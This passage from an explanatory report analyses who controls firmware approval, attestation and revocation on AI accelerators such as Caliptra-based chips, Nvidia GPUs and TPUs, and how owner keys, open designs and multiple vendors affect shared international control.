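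Approving each training run would require the most complex system. The developer would declare the run's computations in advance, the parties would sign the declaration, and the guarantee processor would check that the accelerator performed the declared computations, for example by redoing a random sample of them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a language for such declarations and a system to check them would take about 20 person-years. Even then, the checks could not distinguish between uses that require the same computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching software for vulnerabilities, whether to repair or exploit them.

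Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia do not appear to have documented any of these mechanisms in an accelerator. Nvidia's H100 comes closest to metering, with built-in counters for operations, memory use and power. But the counters are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat because firmware can access them. The closest commercial product to licensing is Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee, but one company controls it.

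A basic licence check could come first, as a firmware update for existing accelerators, but it would require the help of the manufacturer that signs the firmware. Building a guarantee processor into new chips would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work until such chips replace older ones in the most advanced AI development.

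## Do open roots of trust make shared control easier than Nvidia's design?

Open roots of trust make shared control easier to build, because a Caliptra chip can require a second party's signature and Nvidia's GPUs, as documented, cannot. But they don't ensure that different parties hold the two keys. Companies that put Caliptra in accelerators for their own data centres would hold both, whereas Nvidia sells its chips to other companies.

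The table shows who holds the four powers over each chip. It assumes that TPU, Trainium and Maia chips are in their designers' own data centres and that the Nvidia GPU is in another company's cloud. The Caliptra row describes what the design allows, but a particular chip may allow less.

| Chip | Approves firmware | Issues identities | Judges attestations | Revokes or disables | What an outsider can check |
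|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google | Google | Google | Google | Hashes of some server programs, not the firmware |
| Trainium | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon; tenants for their own software | Amazon | A tenant's own software, not the firmware |
| Maia | Probably Microsoft alone | Probably Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft | Almost nothing |
| Generic Caliptra chip | Vendor, plus the owner if the chip holds its key hash | Vendor; the owner can add certificates | Anyone with the reports and known good values | Operator, and whoever can burn the fuses | The public design and the reports, not the finished circuits |
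| Nvidia GPU | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia, or a customer using Nvidia's reference values | Nvidia revokes certificates; the operator can switch it off | The reports, not the GPU's firmware source or circuits |

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of Caliptra and Nvidia's design as a basis for shared control. Researchers and companies have argued separately about open designs, trust in hardware and single points of control. The arguments about who would hold an owner key, how the number of vendors changes the risk, and how openness and keys combine are inferred from the specifications.

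### What rivals can learn from a public design

Petrie and colleagues argue that devices that enforce rules on AI chips would have to be fully open source, open to audit and resistant to tampering even by states for all parties to trust them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check each other's compliance, explains that a country may distrust the companies that designed and made the chips, especially in an agreement between the United States and China. It suggests that extensive disclosure of the design, combined with checks on the hardware, might help.

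In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia executives over suspected "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The GPU's firmware is closed, so the regulators could not check Nvidia's denial themselves. If the H20 had contained Caliptra, Chinese engineers could at least have read the published code for its root of trust, but a tracking function could still have been elsewhere in the chip.

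Andrew Huang, a hardware designer who helped build an open-source laptop, doubts that openness helps much. In Bunnie Studios' *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn’t Solve the Trust Problem*, he concludes that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware". His main reason is that a finished chip has no hash that users could compare with the audited design. The only way he mentions to check a chip without taking it apart is to use a microscope the size of a building. Someone could also tamper with a chip at any stage as it passes through factories, couriers, customs offices and warehouses. A tampered chip could even compute false hashes that make bad software look good.

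Publishing a design helps outsiders find accidental flaws, although Huang is right that it cannot prove what is inside a particular chip. NCC Group (2023) found a flaw that could let Caliptra run unsigned firmware. Any government can search Caliptra's code for similar flaws, but with a closed design it needs the vendor's permission or has to test the chip without seeing the design.

Huang also recommends keeping hardware simple enough to inspect and verifying whole systems instead of single components. Caliptra is only one block of a chip, and the Hot Chips engineers promised transparency about what enters and leaves but "not explicitly what's inside". An inspectorate could use Caliptra to learn which firmware an accelerator had loaded, but not to find a hidden circuit in its compute cores.

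A small, separate security chip would be easier to inspect, but it would bring back the exposed wiring that Caliptra avoids. Petrie and colleagues try to make inspection easier without exposing the wiring by sealing a simple second chip in the same enclosure as the accelerator. Huang's own secure device uses an FPGA, whose circuits can be rearranged at random so that an attacker doesn't know where to plant a backdoor. That approach might suit the second chip, but Huang describes a known attack on the FPGA model he chose that recovers its encryption key after about 24 hours of physical access and 1.6 million messages chosen by the attacker.

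### One verifier for several vendors

If several vendors used Caliptra, an inspectorate could check all their chips in much the same way. The Hot Chips engineers showed the alternative, a server whose components all report to Microsoft's attestation service but have different roots of trust, or none. They called this variety a "massive drain" on operations and customers' experience.

The savings would grow with the number of verifiers. If *v* vendors each use their own format and *n* organisations want to check every vendor's chips, they need

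*v* × *n*

pieces of connecting software. With a common format, each vendor and each organisation needs only one, so the total is

*v* + *n*

For five vendors and three verifiers, that is 8 instead of 15.

But a verifier that can read a report may still not know whether the firmware it lists is safe. Caliptra's own firmware is public, so a verifier can compute its expected hashes from the source. The firmware for an accelerator's compute cores differs between vendors and may be closed, so the verifier would need a list of good hashes from each vendor, just as Nvidia's customers need one from Nvidia.

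The common format is also incomplete. Installing operators' and tenants' own identity certificates requires what CHIPS Alliance calls "proprietary, per-vendor integrations" until Caliptra adopts the planned standard for them.

Vendors could also agree on a format without opening their designs. Caliptra's identity certificates follow DICE, an industry standard that a closed root of trust could implement too. Sharing code makes the chips more likely to behave alike, which helps a verifier, but Nvidia could produce compatible reports while keeping its firmware secret.

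### A specification that four companies share

Changes to Caliptra need a three-quarters vote of its four founders, according to CHIPS Alliance, so no founder can change the official design alone. Bryankel says that engineers from the founding companies validate the design and that outside firms formally verify it. The project publishes its test results with each release. A government that secretly pressured one founder to weaken the design would have to get the change past engineers at the other founders.

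The founders also wanted to stop vendors from adding private features. In 2022, SemiAnalysis reported a rule against proprietary forks of the firmware. Hemaprabhu Jayanna of AMD told the publication that Caliptra was "not a landing pad for vendor 'value adds'". Bryan Kelly of Microsoft said that good security technology often gets worse as managers add other things to it.

However, all four founders are American companies, so the US government could pressure all of them at once. Officials in Beijing might reasonably see little difference between a design controlled by four US companies and one controlled by Nvidia, which is one of the four. The vote also does not cover the firmware that each vendor signs.

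The free licence may help a rival country more than the vote does, because a Chinese company could build Caliptra into its own accelerator without asking the founders. China and the United States could then each inspect the published design behind the other's root of trust. But they would share control only if each also accepted the other's key.

### Two locks, one key holder

The owner key is the strongest technical reason to prefer Caliptra. Kelly told SemiAnalysis that manufacturers could ensure that their devices ran only authentic code, and owners could then restrict the devices to code they had authorised. CHIPS Alliance describes the goal as "dual signature verification of equal imposition". Owners of Nvidia GPUs who wanted an equivalent veto would have to persuade Nvidia to change how the GPUs check firmware, probably by redesigning the read-only code in future chips. Caliptra needs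 no redesign, even if several parties split the owner's key.

But the veto means little if the same company holds both keys. Let *v* stand for the vendor's approval and *o* for the owner's. The chip's rule is

*v* and *o*

When Google designs a TPU and also owns it, Google makes both decisions, and the rule reduces to

*v* and *v* = *v*

Amazon and Microsoft would be in the same position if they used Caliptra in accelerators for their own data centres. The second key would still hinder a thief or a rogue employee, but the company's leadership could order both signatures.

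A company that also runs the data centre faces even fewer checks. It has the access needed to use the vendor's override key, and it decides who receives attestation reports. If it installed altered firmware, only its own staff would be certain to see the new hash.

Such a company could let an outside body hold the owner key. For this to be a real check, each chip would need to hold the hash of that key, have no working override, and use subsystem mode so that Caliptra also verifies the accelerator's other firmware. The vendor would also need to keep its own signature on that firmware, or the outside body could approve it alone. None of this needs a scientific breakthrough, but no company appears to have announced plans to do it.

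Owner keys are more useful to a cloud company that buys chips than to one that designs its own. If Nvidia's GPUs contained Caliptra and held Microsoft's key hash, Microsoft could refuse firmware that Nvidia had signed. Caliptra might contribute more to shared control inside Nvidia's chips than inside Microsoft's own Maia. The same could be true of the TPUs that Google now sells, if the buyers received an owner key.

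Buyers cannot assume that a chip has these features. SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. By late 2026, neither Google nor Microsoft had identified an accelerator model that contains it. Because CHIPS Alliance makes both the owner-key fuses and subsystem mode optional, a law or contract that required only "Caliptra" would guarantee very little. It would have to specify the mode, the owner's key and how to handle the override.

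### More vendors, more keys

If five companies supplied the world's accelerators, an agreement on shared control would have to bind all five. An inspectorate would need to follow each company's firmware releases and examine how each had connected the root of trust. Any company that refused to join could sell unrestricted chips to customers who wanted to avoid the rules.

Dividing the market would also spread the risk. Suppose each vendor has a 2% chance each year of misusing its signing key or losing it to a thief. With a single vendor, there is a 2% chance that every chip is exposed. With five equal vendors that fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is

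1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵ ≈ 9.6%

but each failure affects only a fifth of the chips. The average share of chips exposed is 2% in both cases. The difference is in the worst outcome, because the chance that all five fail in the same year is

0.02⁵ ≈ 3 in a billion

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. An agreement that a single breach would ruin would be easier to keep with one vendor. People who mainly fear that one actor could take over most of the world's AI chips should prefer several vendors.

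Failures at different vendors would not be fully independent. One government could give orders to several vendors, and a common design could give them all the same flaw. A serious vulnerability in Caliptra's read-only code could affect every vendor that had used that version, and no firmware update could correct the code itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that fixing flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Vendors with different closed designs would be less likely to share a flaw, though each design would get less outside scrutiny.

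### Nvidia's customers as a second party

Nvidia usually doesn't own or operate the GPUs it sells, so control over their firmware is already divided. Before altered firmware can run on a GPU in another company's cloud, Nvidia must sign it and someone must install it. Nvidia normally relies on the cloud company or its tenant to do the installation. Google can both sign and install firmware for the TPUs in its own data centres.

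Nvidia's closed design has an advantage over TPU, Trainium and Maia as their designers normally use them, because changing its firmware usually takes more than one company. This shared control is weak, since the GPU doesn't check whether the cloud company agreed, and an intruder who controls the server could install any version that Nvidia has signed. Companies also install routine driver updates without being able to read all the firmware inside. With an owner key, the chip itself would require the owner's approval.

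One could also argue that governments would find it simpler to deal with one dominant company than with many, though no researcher or policy writer appears to have said this outright about Nvidia and shared control. Ansari makes a similar point about chip manufacturing, which is concentrated enough to make hardware controls practical for now but may not stay that way. Ansari cites an estimate that metering hardware would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely, by which time the opportunity may have passed. If so, the time needed to get several vendors to agree would be a real disadvantage.

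Congressman Bill Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurances on chip tracking suggests that a government can sometimes learn more from the leading supplier than from an association that speaks for the whole industry. Newsroom America notes that his account goes further than anything Nvidia has said publicly, but one person's account is weak evidence.

Congress also has considerable power over that supplier. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a Senate committee chairman gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them would stop Nvidia and other chip makers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Such regulation gives one government more control over chips, but shared control would also require the consent of other parties.

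Nvidia has made one of the better arguments against concentrating control. In its 2025 statement on kill switches, it wrote that "hard-coded, single-point controls are always a bad idea". Its example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a system that gave the government access to the keys. Researchers found flaws that could let attackers tamper with the chip, and the backdoor damaged users' confidence. Nvidia recommended several layers of safeguards, so that no single weakness could compromise a system.

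Nvidia was arguing against government controls, but its reasoning also counts against a signing key that only one company holds. Requiring a second signature would add another layer of defence. The second key would only let its holder refuse new firmware, whereas Clipper's keys let the government read private messages. Giving a government the second key would therefore differ from Clipper, though Nvidia might argue that any government key repeats that mistake. The expiring licences that some researchers propose are much closer to the kill switches Nvidia opposes, because they let outsiders stop a working chip.

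### Open design and dispersed keys

Whether a design is open and whether independent parties hold its keys are two separate questions. All four combinations are possible:

| | One company holds the keys | Independent parties hold the keys |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed design** | Nvidia's GPU firmware | Attestation of an AMD processor with an Nvidia GPU |
| **Open design** | Probably Microsoft's Azure Integrated HSM | A Caliptra chip locked to an independent buyer |

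Suppose a vendor's leadership secretly orders a change to a chip's firmware. Who could stop it, and who would notice?

Nvidia could change its GPU firmware without an outsider's approval. The altered firmware would produce a new hash, but Nvidia publishes the list of acceptable hashes and could add this one. A tenant who accepted only versions it had already tested would detect the change, but most tenants would probably see the GPU pass the check as usual.

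Microsoft plans to publish the firmware, driver and other software for its Integrated HSM, the chip that protects keys in Azure servers. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* says that openness lets "customers, partners, and regulators" validate the chip's design choices. Microsoft designs the chip and uses it in its own servers, so it presumably also controls the firmware keys. A regulator with access to an attestation report could detect a secret firmware change by comparing the hash in the report with the published code, but it could not block the change.

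Open designs can even deliberately concentrate control in one party. OpenTitan reserves some of the start-up code for the chip's maker, and no owner can change that code or take away the maker's control over it. This protects later buyers, who have to trust the maker but not every previous owner.

Closed designs can have independent key holders. A tenant who uses an AMD processor with an Nvidia GPU can refuse to release a model's weights until it has valid reports on both. AMD's keys support one report and Nvidia's support the other, so neither company can forge both. Each company still approves its own firmware alone, so this arrangement divides the power to issue identities but not the power to change the chips.

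The Clipper chip also had a classified encryption method, and two US government agencies each held half of every chip's key. Both agencies were in the executive branch, so splitting the keys achieved little, because the president could give orders to both.

In a stronger version, a foreign government might allow Nvidia's GPUs into its public data centres only if they required the government's signature on new firmware. The government could then block a secret change, but if the source code stayed closed, it would have to either sign files it did not understand or refuse them and risk leaving known flaws in place.

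Nvidia could solve much of this problem without making its firmware open source, because shared control only requires that the key holders can inspect the firmware. Nvidia could show them the code privately and let them confirm that it produces the file they are asked to sign. But the public would have to trust the key holders, and Nvidia would have to let foreign officials study some of its most valuable code.

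If a Caliptra chip is locked to an independent buyer, the buyer can check the vendor's firmware release against the public source before signing it. If the vendor has slipped in a change, the buyer can refuse to sign, and the chip will not run the altered version unless the vendor can remove the buyer as owner. This check is fully available only for Caliptra's own firmware. The buyer may also be able to veto firmware for the compute cores, but if the vendor keeps that source secret, the buyer has nothing to check the release against, like the foreign government signing Nvidia's files.
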